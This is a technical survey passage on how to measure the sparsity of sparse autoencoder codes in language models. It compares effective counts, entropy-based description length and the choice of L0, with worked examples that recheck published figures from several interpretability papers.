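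Jin and colleagues use squared shares for the final hidden states of language models, whose entries can be negative. They exponentiate the entropy of these shares, divide by the number of entries, and call the result "effective rank". The states were sparser on harder mathematics problems by both this measure and the Hoyer score.

Activation shares are meaningful only if the decoder directions have comparable lengths. If the decoder directions of B's three weak latents were 13 times as long as the strong latent's, all four latents would add vectors of equal length to the reconstruction. Multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction would then raise the effective count from 1.99 to 4.

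Shares based on each latent's exact contribution to the reconstruction have the same problem with overlapping latents as a count based on contributions. Some contributions are also negative and can't be shares, so a researcher would have to set them to zero or use another measure of importance.

### Using the dataset count to measure superposition

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use the dataset count to measure the studied network itself. They train an SAE on a layer, sum each latent's activations over many inputs, and take the exponential of the entropy of the resulting shares. They call this number F, the "effective features", and divide it by N, the number of neurons in the layer. In their terms, a layer with a ratio above 1 is in superposition.

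Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the minimum number of neurons needed to avoid interference, but this is too strong. Two latents with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an F of 1.38, yet if they vary independently, a layer needs two neurons to represent both without interference. Shannon's theorem, which they cite, concerns the number of bits needed to name items drawn one at a time, whereas a layer has to carry several features at once.

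Researchers tested the measure on 100 toy networks that each represented 20 features with five neurons, with the features ranging from almost always active to almost always absent. For each network, they calculated a reference value from the weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on the activations and calculated the value from the SAE alone. The two values had a correlation of 0.94. An older measure based on the size of the weights failed when applied to the SAEs.

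This shows that the SAE preserves the ranking of the toy networks well. A high correlation doesn't show that F's absolute value is right, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. Better evidence for the absolute value comes from small networks that reverse or sort a sequence. F settled at about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, and performance fell when Bereska and colleagues compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than F.

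The result also depends on the SAE's width and L1 penalty. On an artificial task with a known structure, they varied the width from half to 16 times the number of neurons:

- With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or 1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew.
- With a coefficient of 0.01, F kept rising, which they attribute to the SAE splitting single features into many latents.
- With a coefficient of 10, the penalty suppressed the features entirely.

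L1 can change F even when the same latents stay active. Suppose two latents would have activations of 4 and 1 without a penalty. With λ = 1, each shrinks by 0.5, to 3.5 and 0.5, and the order 1 count falls from 1.65 to 1.46. Bereska and colleagues miss this effect in their appendix because they derive each activation as the latent's match with the part of the input that the other latents leave unexplained, divided by λ. With decoder directions of length 1, the correct result is the match minus λ/2.

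Bereska and colleagues measured F on Pythia-70M using existing SAEs with 32,768 latents for each layer. F was highest for the MLP outputs, lower for the residual stream and lowest for attention. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before a final drop. For MLP layer 1, they report that 21,000 latents were active at least once and that F was 5,600, about 11 times the layer's 512 outputs. Elsewhere in the paper they put the peak for the same layer at 10,000, about 20 times the number of outputs, so the size of the peak is uncertain.

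Bereska and colleagues recommend F for comparing networks under identical SAE settings, not as a literal number of features. F is inflated when the SAE splits one feature into several latents and deflated when it merges or misses features. A latent's activation strength may also not match its importance, and the entropy calculation ignores dependence between latents. They used F to track changes in networks and found that it dropped sharply when a small network stopped memorising an arithmetic task and began to generalise. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to inputs designed to fool it, raised F in some networks and lowered it in others.

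They tried to use the eigenvalues of a co-activation matrix to account for latents that fire together, but gave up because they believed the matrix's rank could not exceed the number of neurons. That limit holds for linear codes, but codes produced with a ReLU can exceed it. If a single neuron takes the values 1 and −1, two latents with opposite directions produce the codes [1, 0] and [0, 1], whose co-activation matrix has rank 2. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) computes an effective rank for SAE codes as the exponential of the entropy of such a matrix's normalised eigenvalues. This measure counts two latents that always fire together at the same strength as one, while F counts them as two.

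### Whether entropy is the only right choice

Bereska and colleagues argue that entropy is the only principled basis for an effective count. They list five properties of entropy: it gives the shortest possible average code length, is additive for independent sets of features, changes continuously, is highest when all shares are equal, and rises whenever a new feature has a positive share.

Three of these properties hold at every order above 0, not just order 1. At each of these orders, the logarithm of the count is continuous for a fixed number of latents, highest for equal shares, and additive for independent sets. At order 2, for example, combining two independent sets multiplies their sums of squared shares, so the effective counts multiply and their logarithms add.

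The last property is false for entropy if taken literally. If we start with 100 equally strong latents and add one that accounts for half of the new total activation, L0 rises to 101, but the order 1 count falls from 100 to 20. The property holds if all the latents remain equally strong, but then it holds at every order.

*Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book on the axioms behind diversity measures, proves that Hill numbers of every order are effective numbers and satisfy the replication principle, a general form of Jost's doubling property. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) cites a theorem that, within a broad class of averages, only the Hill numbers satisfy this principle. The theorem does not determine which order to use.

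According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), order 1 is the only order that satisfies the axioms and also separates diversity within groups from diversity between them. Jost adds that it weights each species exactly by its frequency, whereas lower orders favour rare species and higher orders favour common ones. Entropy also gives the shortest code length, the remaining property on Bereska and colleagues' list.

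Order 1 is therefore the best choice for relating per-token counts to a dataset count. There is still no settled answer, from these arguments, to how much weak latents should be discounted when estimating how many a person should read on one token. Reporting orders 0, 1 and 2 together takes hardly any extra computation and shows whether a comparison depends on the choice of order.

### When one strong latent hides the others

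The most serious objection to effective counts is that a strong activation need not be an important one. Suppose 20 informative latents each activate at 1 on a token, and another latent activates at 80 on every token. L0 is 21, but the effective count is 3.0 at order 1 and 1.6 at order 2. Without the constant latent, the effective count would be 20 at every order. The constant latent makes the code look very sparse even though it carries no information about this token.

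Zhang and Wang found that, across hundreds of SAEs, the ten latents that fired most often accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input. Even if one latent accounted for all of that and 49 others shared the rest equally, the order 1 count would be 48, compared with 50 for an even split. In some SAEs, though, the ten accounted for more than 30%, and one latent with a 30% share would lower the count to 28.

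They also found that SAEs with a lower L0 tended to have more dominant latents. In SAEs for GPT-2 Small, the relationship held for 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture. They leave open whether a stronger sparsity constraint separates features more finely or mainly suppresses the weaker latents. The latents with the largest average shares were less interpretable and more likely to have near-duplicates in the dictionary. A low effective count may therefore mean that a few hard-to-interpret latents account for most of the code.

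A researcher could calculate the effective count separately for latents that fire on nearly every token and for the rest. This restores the count of 20 in the example, but it requires a frequency cut-off and would also set aside dense latents with a real function, such as the position latents that Sun and colleagues identified. Subtracting each latent's average activation is more selective. A constant latent then contributes nothing, which is appropriate because the decoder's offset could replace it. Deviations from the average can be negative, so the shares need absolute or squared values, and latents that are usually inactive would then have small non-zero shares on every token.

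Weighting each latent by its effect on the model's predictions addresses the objection most directly. However, it takes much more compute and has the same problems with overlapping latents and negative contributions as weighting by reconstruction.

Zhang and Wang defend attention to activation shares on different grounds, arguing that misunderstanding a latent that accounts for a large part of the SAE's output distorts a large part of any explanation built on that output. This is a good reason to check dominant latents first, even when they are uninformative, but it doesn't justify ignoring the 20 weaker latents in the example. Someone who read only three latents because the effective count was 3.0 would miss most of what distinguishes that token from others.

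## Description length in bits

Effective counts discount weak latents but, like L0, don't depend on how many latents the dictionary contains. Identifying 50 active latents among a million takes more information than identifying 50 among a thousand. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit a code, so it depends on dictionary width and activation precision as well as L0.

### The SAE as a message

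Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending a model's activation vectors to a friend, who must recover them to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then one code for each token. The friend runs each code through the decoder to get the approximate vector. The description length is the total number of bits in the codes and the decoder.

The decoder adds fewer bits per token as the text gets longer, because its total size is fixed. The public GPT-2 SAE has 25,000 decoder directions with 768 entries each, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits per entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave this out, since it comes to only 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens. It would be 1,536 bits per token if the text had only 100,000 tokens, which is more than the codes themselves take.

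If the friend knows nothing about how often each latent fires, the sender has to give two facts about every active latent. Its label, one of D possibilities, takes log₂ D bits, and its activation takes B bits, where B is the chosen precision. Latents that the sender doesn't mention are zero. The cost per token is therefore at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For two dictionaries with the same width and precision, the bracket is the same, so this bound ranks them exactly as L0 does. It adds information only when the widths differ, because each doubling of the width adds one bit per active latent. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs on GPT-4 gives an example, here with 7-bit activations:

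| Width | Active latents | Predicted error | Bits per active latent | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.42 | 24 | 768 |
| 131,072 | 64 | 0.37 | 24 | 1,536 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.36 | 27 | 864 |

Starting from the first row, doubling the number of active latents adds 768 bits per token. Making the dictionary eight times wider adds only 96 bits and lowers the error slightly more than doubling does. L0 can't be used for this comparison because it doesn't account for dictionary width.

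The bound is loose because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the labels, which carries no information. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) avoid this in their work on images by sending the number of active entries, then a single index that identifies the combination. For 65 latents out of 25,000, the two parts take 662 bits, compared with 950 for 65 separate labels.

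### Rechecking the GPT-2 figures

Ayonrinde and colleagues use GPT-2 to argue that an ordinary SAE gives a shorter message than two extremes, sending the 768 raw activations or using a "one-hot" dictionary. A one-hot dictionary has a separate latent for every possible input, so exactly one latent is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training sequences were 128 tokens long, so this dictionary needs 50,257¹²⁸ latents.

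| Message | Calculation | Bits per token | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One-hot code | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 | 13,993 |

The published figure for the one-hot code doesn't follow from the formula, which adds the 1,999 bits of the label to the 7 bits of an activation. When a reader of the forum version could not reproduce the figure, Ayonrinde and colleagues replied that they had multiplied the two numbers. They pointed out that 1,999 bits would still be more than 1,405.

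So the SAE keeps first place, but its advantage over the one-hot code shrinks from a factor of ten to 43%. The correction also reverses the order of the two extremes, since the one-hot code now beats the raw activations. (The raw activations can be negative, so they really need an eighth bit for the sign, which brings them to 6,144.)

The one-hot code needs many bits only because it covers every possible sequence. A dictionary with one latent for each token of a billion-token dataset would need just 30 bits per label and would reconstruct that dataset perfectly. But its decoder would need a 6,144-bit row for every token, as much as sending the raw activations. Leaving the decoder out of the calculation is therefore safe only when the dictionary is much smaller than the dataset.

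### Coding each latent by its frequency

A friend who knows how often each latent fires can make do with a shorter message, in the same way that Morse code saves time by giving common letters short symbols. For a latent with firing frequency f, the lowest possible average cost of saying whether it is active is its entropy:

h(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f)

Encoding a latent's activation value takes extra bits only when the latent fires. *BitSparse* (2026), which compresses the activations of ordinary ReLU networks, likewise divides the bits into those that record which entries are non-zero and those that record their values.

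Entropy coding gives different description lengths for two dictionaries with the same L0. Dictionary P has 5,000 latents that each fire on 1% of tokens, while Q has 100 latents that each fire on 45% and 5,000 that each fire on 0.1%.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean L0 | 50 | 50 |
| Bound, with 7-bit activations | 964 bits | 966 bits |
| Entropy of which latents fire | 404 bits | 156 bits |
| The same, plus 7 bits per activation | 754 bits | 506 bits |

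Q needs fewer bits because most of its activations are unsurprising. Dividing h(f) by f gives the bits per firing, which is 2.2 for a latent that fires on 45% of tokens, 8.1 at 1% and 11.4 at 0.1%. The frequency penalty of Smith and colleagues instead scores Q as much worse than P, so training with it would push a dictionary in the opposite direction from training for short messages.

The low cost in bits is appropriate only if people can learn what the dense latents mean.

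Entropy handles constant latents better than effective counts do. A latent with the same activation on every token adds no bits to the description length, because the receiver already knows its value.

### Independent additivity

Adding up the entropies of separate latents gives the shortest message only if the latents fire independently. If Q's dense latents formed 50 pairs with opposite directions, and the two latents in a pair never fired together, coding each pair as a unit would take 1.37 bits instead of 1.99. This would lower Q's total from 156 bits to about 125. The shortest possible message would require a coding scheme that used every such dependency.

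Ayonrinde and colleagues deliberately rule this out by requiring independent additivity, which means that the explanation of a whole code is approximately the sum of the explanations of its latents. Their example is the phrase "big blue bouncy ball", which a listener can understand one word at a time. Without this property, a person would have to study combinations of latents, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has over 312 million pairs alone.

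A linear decoder meets the requirement because each latent adds its own vector, regardless of which others are active. A nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the effect of one latent would then depend on the others. For the same reason, Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the number of bits needed to encode each latent separately, even when encoding them jointly would take fewer bits.

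But linearity guarantees only that the vectors add up. For example, a person still can't explain a context-binding latent without looking at the rest of the text.

### When splitting a feature saves bits

Wider SAEs often split one feature into several latents. Sometimes this reveals a useful distinction, but Bricken and colleagues also found dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that L0 encourages wasteful splitting and that description length can discourage it.

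Their toy model has two features, A and B, that are either on or off. One dictionary has a latent for each. The other has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input equally well. If A and B are each on for 10% of tokens, the results are:

| | A and B independent (together on 1% of tokens) | Strongly correlated (together on 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| L0, two latents | 0.20 | 0.20 |
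| L0, three latents | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits, two latents | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits, three latents | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| Bits, best joint code for either dictionary | 0.938 | 0.680 |

Splitting always lowers L0, because one latent replaces two whenever A and B occur together. It increases the description length when the features are independent and decreases it when they are strongly correlated. The description length is unchanged when they occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, a correlation of roughly 0.16.

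The last row shows that the two dictionaries carry exactly the same information, so a code that exploited all dependencies would need the same number of bits for both. One dictionary needs more bits only because each latent must be coded separately. When A and B are independent, separate coding wastes bits on the three latents, which never fire together, and when A and B are correlated, it wastes bits on the two latents, which often do.

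The penalty for splitting independent features is also small, under 2%, and it applies only because the features in the example have no strength. If every activation also took 7 bits, splitting would save 0.07 bits on activations and add only 0.016 bits for labels. Reconstruction would get worse, because a single latent for "both" could not reproduce two strengths that vary separately. Still, the example gives little reason to expect that counting bits would prevent much splitting in a real SAE.

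Description length and L0 also rank hierarchical and ordinary SAEs differently. Suppose 10% of tokens concern animals, and half of these concern birds. An ordinary SAE might learn one latent for birds and one for other animals, with an L0 of 0.10 and a description length of 0.573 bits. A hierarchical SAE would have one latent for all animals and another for birds, which the sender transmits only when the first is active. This takes 0.569 bits, but L0 rises to 0.15. (The paper's formula for L0 mistakenly adds 0.5, the probability that an animal is a bird, instead of 0.05, the probability that a token concerns a bird.) Sending the hierarchy never takes more bits, but in this example it saves less than 1% and gives a person 50% more active latents to read.

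### The experiment on handwritten digits

To see which dictionary has the shortest description in practice, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error. They used a mean squared error of 0.0150.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and values of L0 that all reach this error.
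3. Round the activations as coarsely as possible without changing the error much. About 5 bits per non-zero activation was enough, and changed the error by about 0.0001.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded activations and add these up.
5. Choose the SAE with the lowest total.

The total description length was high at both extremes and lowest in between. In narrow dictionaries with a high L0, most of the bits encoded the activations, and the latents were small fragments of digits or diffuse patterns like principal components. In wide dictionaries with a low L0, most of the bits encoded labels, and the latents looked like whole digits copied from the training set. At the minimum, the latents were longer line segments, resembling pen strokes, that several digits could share.

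This is a success for description length, because L0 alone would have favoured the memorised digits. The description length also started to rise at about the width where latents began to die, although Ayonrinde and colleagues did not test that link systematically. But they judged the latents by eye, on small images where strokes are an obvious feature to look for. A stronger test would compare dictionaries with equal error on a language model and check whether people find the one with the shortest codes easiest to understand.

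The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Bricken and colleagues abandoned an information-based measure that had favoured some very dense codes. The difference may be partly because their total allowed a low error to make up for the extra latents, while the MNIST procedure holds the error fixed.

### Paying for the reconstruction error

Less accurate messages can be shorter, and the GPT-2 comparison doesn't hold accuracy equal, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the two extremes lose nothing. According to a standard result in information theory, sending an entry of the raw activations with a squared error of 7% of its variance takes at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, if the sender codes many vectors together. For 768 entries that is 1,473 bits, barely more than the SAE's 1,405. Most of the SAE's apparent fourfold compression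 therefore came from the lost 7%. A tighter code would shorten the SAE's message, but the message for the raw activations could also be shortened by a code that used the uneven spread of their variance.

When SAEs are compared at equal error, the result can still depend on the error level chosen. A commenter on the forum version asked whether one SAE might need fewer bits at a large error and another at a small one. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected this to happen if all SAEs used the same fixed precision, but they had not tested it carefully.

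One way to avoid the problem is to include the error in the description length. Ramírez and Sapiro add up the bits needed to describe the code, the dictionary, and the residual, which is the difference between the original data and the reconstruction. The receiver can then recover the original exactly, so every candidate conveys the same data. If a dictionary is too small, the residual takes more bits to describe, and if it is too large, the dictionary itself does. They use the total to choose the dictionary's width and the sparsity of each code without tuning either by hand, and apply the method to removing noise from images and classifying them.

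*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets a training loss in the same three parts. The squared error represents the residual, and the L1 norm represents the codes. The dictionary term penalizes each direction by its largest coefficient anywhere in the data, so a direction that no input uses adds nothing to the loss.

The most developed recent application is in vision, where *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups latents into blocks that switch on together. A block might represent a rabbit's face, with its coordinates distinguishing the nose from the eyes. L0 is a poor basis for comparing such a dictionary with an ordinary SAE, because it depends on whether one counts active blocks or active coordinates. The paper instead compares them by the number of bits needed to encode which blocks are active,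 their coordinates, the residual and the dictionary.

Blocks save bits mainly on the labels that identify which blocks are active. Identifying 32 active blocks out of 8,192 takes 298 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same 96 directions individually out of 24,576 would take 902 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual, but the sender has to transmit more coordinates.

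Fel and colleagues chose the permitted error by degrading the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until performance on other tasks fell. Classification and segmentation got worse only after about 20% of the variance was removed, and depth estimation after about 10%. They then compared 288 dictionaries. With 20% error allowed, dictionaries whose directions are at right angles within each block gave their shortest descriptions with two to four directions per block, and they beat single directions at every width and sparsity tested. For a kind of dictionary with an unconstrained decoder, the best block size was one to three, so single directions were sometimes best. Description length changed little near the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues trust only the general advantage of blocks, not any exact size.

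Matching the squared error still doesn't ensure that two messages carry the same information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small from the same starting weights. One SAE in each pair had an extra loss term for preserving whatever a linear probe could predict from the original vectors. The two SAEs in each pair had nearly the same L0 (about 31) and reconstruction error, but the distortion in the probes' predictions was about 11% lower with the extra term.

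### Precision and coding scheme are choices

The ranking of SAEs by description length can change with the activation precision a researcher chooses, even though a measure in bits looks more objective than L0. With 7-bit activations, the SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits, fewer than the 1,458 needed by one with 54 out of 1,048,576. With 16-bit activations the order reverses, to 1,990 bits against 1,944, because the extra precision adds bits for every active latent and labels become a smaller share of the total.

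Rounding also sets a hidden cut-off for which latents count as active. Codes A (four activations of 4), B (13 and three of 1) and C (10, 5.5 and five of 0.1) come from a dictionary of 16 latents, so each label takes 4 bits. If activations can go up to 16, steps of 0.5 require 5 bits per activation and steps of 1/16 require 8:

| Rounding step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 bits | 36 bits | 18 bits |
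| 1/16 | 48 bits | 48 bits | 84 bits |

C takes the fewest bits with the coarse step because its five weak activations round to zero. The fine step keeps those activations nonzero, so C then takes by far the most bits. The MNIST procedure makes the choice of step less arbitrary by tying it to an acceptable change in error, though someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use one step size for all latents, so the description length depends on the arbitrary scale of the code. Making a latent's activations ten times as large can add about 3.3 bits to each one. Fixing the length of the decoder directions avoids this, as it does for the L1 norm. The commenter suggested also choosing a separate precision for each latent, since the model might use some features only as switches and others as fine-grained quantities.

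Papers also differ in how they measure message length. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) uses mean L0 and assumes the sender and receiver already share the decoder. Bereska and colleagues use the L1 norm, which is the same for A, B and C. A claim that one dictionary has a shorter description than another is therefore incomplete without the formula used to calculate length.

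### Short messages that people can't read

The most basic objection is that a short message can be hard to understand, as a compressed file is. Independent additivity excludes such compression schemes, but it doesn't ensure that each latent means something on its own.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) distinguish the length of a description of the model's parts and how they fit together from the difficulty of connecting those parts to human concepts. A computer can calculate the length, but the difficulty varies from person to person. Compression improves an explanation only if it reduces the length by more than it increases the difficulty. Gauderis and colleagues conjecture that shorter descriptions are usually also easier to connect to human concepts, because the regularities that a model exploits tend to be ones that people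 also recognise.

Mencattini and colleagues show that mixing concepts in a latent can reduce the sum of L0 and error. In their simplified setting, concepts have directions at right angles and are either on or off. If each latent stands for one concept, dropping a concept from the dictionary lowers L0 by exactly as much as it raises the error, so the sum can't fall. But if two concepts always occur together, representing the pair with one latent halves L0 and adds no error. In a test on synthetic data, with 20 concepts represented in six dimensions, discouraging mixed latents led to a higher L0, a higher error or both.

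The splitting example has the same problem. When A and B occur together on 8% of tokens, the dictionary with the shorter description is the one whose most active latent represents both at once. That is reasonable if the combination is a concept of its own, as "New York" is, but otherwise the description is shorter because a latent mixes two unrelated things. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs forced to use too few latents learn such mixtures, and that these reconstruct synthetic data better than the correct features do at the same L0. The wrong dictionary can therefore have the shorter description even when the error is held fixed.

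The usual formulas for SAEs can't capture this because they assign the same number of bits to a label whether the latent is simple or complicated. For the related problem of splitting a network's weights into components, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) adds log₂ C bits for each active component, where C is the number of components, to a term for how complicated the active components are. Without the complexity term, the description is shortest when everything is merged into one component, which is the original network.

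In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended this line of work to a 67-million-parameter language model. They limited complexity in advance by building everything from rank-one matrices, the simplest possible kind, and used description length to decide which of these to group into larger components. They rarely needed to group them, because the individual matrices were usually interpretable on their own.

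## Whether a lower L0 is always better

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE has a correct L0, which depends on how many features are really active, and that a lower value damages the latents. This conflicts with reading a sparsity–reconstruction plot as if L0 were a free choice, with fewer active latents always better at the same error. They tested their claim on synthetic data with a known true L0, then looked for signs of the same damage in language models.

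### Five features with a true L0 of 2

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest experiment uses five orthogonal features, of which two are active on average. Feature 0 is correlated with each of the other four. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on this data with an L0 of 1.8, slightly below the true L0 of 2.

When the correlation was 0.4, the latents for the other four features each included a component of feature 0. When it was −0.4, they each included a small negative component of it. Latents for uncorrelated features didn't mix. Mixing increased as L0 fell further below 2, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

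### Fifty features and a plot that picks the wrong dictionary

A larger experiment used 50 features with randomly chosen correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. One trained with an L0 of 18 learned many of them but also learned some mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. In this experiment, an L0 that was too low did more harm than one that was too high.

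To compare these dictionaries as one would on a sparsity–reconstruction plot, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso limited the SAE with the correct features to 5 active latents. Its mean squared error was 4.88, nearly 80% higher than the 2.73 of the SAE trained at an L0 of 5, so anyone choosing between them by error at equal L0 would reject the correct dictionary. SAEs trained at an L0 of 1 or 2 explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary did at the same L0, although their latents hardly resembled the features.

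If L0 falls too low during training, raising it later may not fix the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that such an SAE can get permanently stuck in a poor solution, so they recommend starting with L0 too high and lowering it to the correct value.

### Why mixing lowers the error

Their proof begins with two features at right angles, each with strength 1, and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. One latent always points along feature 2, and the question is where the other should point:

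| Direction of the other latent | Error when feature 1 is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 of feature 1 and 0.4 of feature 2 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent reconstructs feature 1 alone with a slight error, but it recovers most of the input when both features are present. The SAE could do even better if the feature 2 latent could also change direction. If that latent pointed along the sum of the two features and the other pointed along feature 1, the SAE would reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent.

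A second theorem extends the argument to any number of features. Suppose latent i is active on some inputs where feature j is also present, but the limit on active latents excludes latent j. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the squared error on those inputs by about 2εmᵢmⱼ, where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On other inputs where latent i fires, the error rises only in proportion to ε². With strengths of 1 and a tilt of 0.1, the error falls by 0.198 on each input where latent j is excluded and rises by 0.01 on each input without feature j. For a small enough tilt, the reduction always outweighs the increase, so training will move away from the correct dictionary.

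The theorem doesn't fully match the experiments. It assumes an SAE with no bias terms and the same weights in its encoder and decoder, in which case any two features that compete for a place should mix positively, even if they are uncorrelated. The paper says the mixing becomes negative when features are anti-correlated, but that doesn't follow from the proof, because the product of two positive feature strengths is never negative.

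The decoder's offset probably explains the difference. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned the first feature correctly, while the offset learned the second at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of inputs containing that feature. An offset can therefore supply the average amount of a missing feature. A latent needs to add more of that feature only if the feature is more common than average when the latent fires, or subtract some if it is rarer.

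### Decoder similarity

Nobody can compare the latents of a real SAE with the model's true features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a symptom of mixing in the decoder alone. If many latents contain a component of the same frequent feature, their directions become more alike. The metric is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions:

c_dec = 2/(D(D − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

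For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature, their cosine similarity is 0.09. Taking the absolute value makes negative components count too. In the 50-feature experiment, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still lowest at roughly the true L0 when the 50 features shared 40 dimensions and so overlapped slightly.

A correct dictionary for a language model would not have a c_dec of zero, since features in superposition overlap. Even random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activation vectors have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017. No single value of c_dec indicates a correct dictionary, so researchers have to train SAEs at many values of L0 and compare their c_dec.

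Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this for Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, with dictionaries of 32,768 latents. They compared c_dec with sparse probing, which tests whether a simple classifier can detect a known concept using only k latents, here 16 or fewer. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of a probe's detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it detects).

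| Model, layer and SAE | Decoder similarity as L0 varies |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7, BatchTopK | Clear minimum, with a sharp rise below about 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5, BatchTopK | Sharp rise below about 200, long shallow stretch above it |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, BatchTopK | Minimum around 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, JumpReLU | Minimum around 250–300 |

In each case, sparse probing worked best near the elbow of the curve, just above the L0 at which decoder similarity starts to rise sharply. An earlier version of the paper used a different metric based on how strongly decoder directions project onto arbitrary inputs. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, that metric also indicated an L0 of 200–250.

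The agreement between two such different tests is the best evidence that a low L0 harms real dictionaries, but it is weaker evidence for an exact value. In the toy models, the minimum of c_dec marked the true L0. On layer 5 of Gemma, the curve is too flat for its minimum to be informative, and only the probing results justify using the elbow instead. Choosing L0 badly also does only moderate harm on these tasks. On layer 12, F1 for probes with 16 latents ranged roughly from 0.78 to 0.84 as L0 went from 10 to several thousand.

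Most public SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, have an L0 below 100. If the correct L0 is closer to 200, many of their latents may be mixtures of features, which would also affect steering a model with a single latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a mixed latent could push a model towards combinations that never occurred in training, such as a token that means dog, cat, bird and fish at once. They offer this as a possible reason for disappointing steering results but did not test it.

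### Sparse probing in larger dictionaries

The probing tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they trained a classifier on the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, public SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes. Dictionary width hardly mattered between 16,000 and a million latents.

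Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing got worse again when L0 rose far above 200, so preserving more of the original vector can't be the only reason a higher L0 helps.

Even the best SAEs were not especially good for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues found that their SAE probes beat standard methods applied to the activation vectors on only 2.2% of the datasets. When they added SAE probes to the standard methods and chose the best method on validation data, average performance fell slightly. A better L0 therefore improves the latents as detectors, but doesn't make them competitive with a classifier trained for the task.

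### One average for latents with different needs

An L0 that suits the dictionary as a whole may still be wrong for many of its latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activation vectors onto the decoder directions of BatchTopK SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and plotted histograms of the projections. If a latent represents a single feature, most activations should project weakly onto its decoder direction, since the feature is usually absent. At L0s of 10 and 2,000, the histograms had a wide peak around zero, as expected if the latents heavily mix features. At an L0 of 200, the peak was much narrower.

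At an L0 of 750, the peak was even narrower, but the histogram also had a large hump of projections above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, so that 750 was too low for some and too high for others. BatchTopK's single threshold makes this likely. But the histograms pool all the latents, so they don't show which ones improved or whether any particular latent fired too often.

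JumpReLU's separate thresholds can avoid part of this problem. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs had lower decoder similarity than BatchTopK SAEs and were much better at sparse probing. In the 50-feature experiment, JumpReLU SAEs trained with a version of Anthropic's 2025 recipe ended up with an L0 close to the true one for a wide range of penalty coefficients.

### Feature absorption

A sparsity target can also damage latents when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined latents for the first letters of words. One SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 59, had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens beginning with S, but on "short" a latent for that word fired instead.

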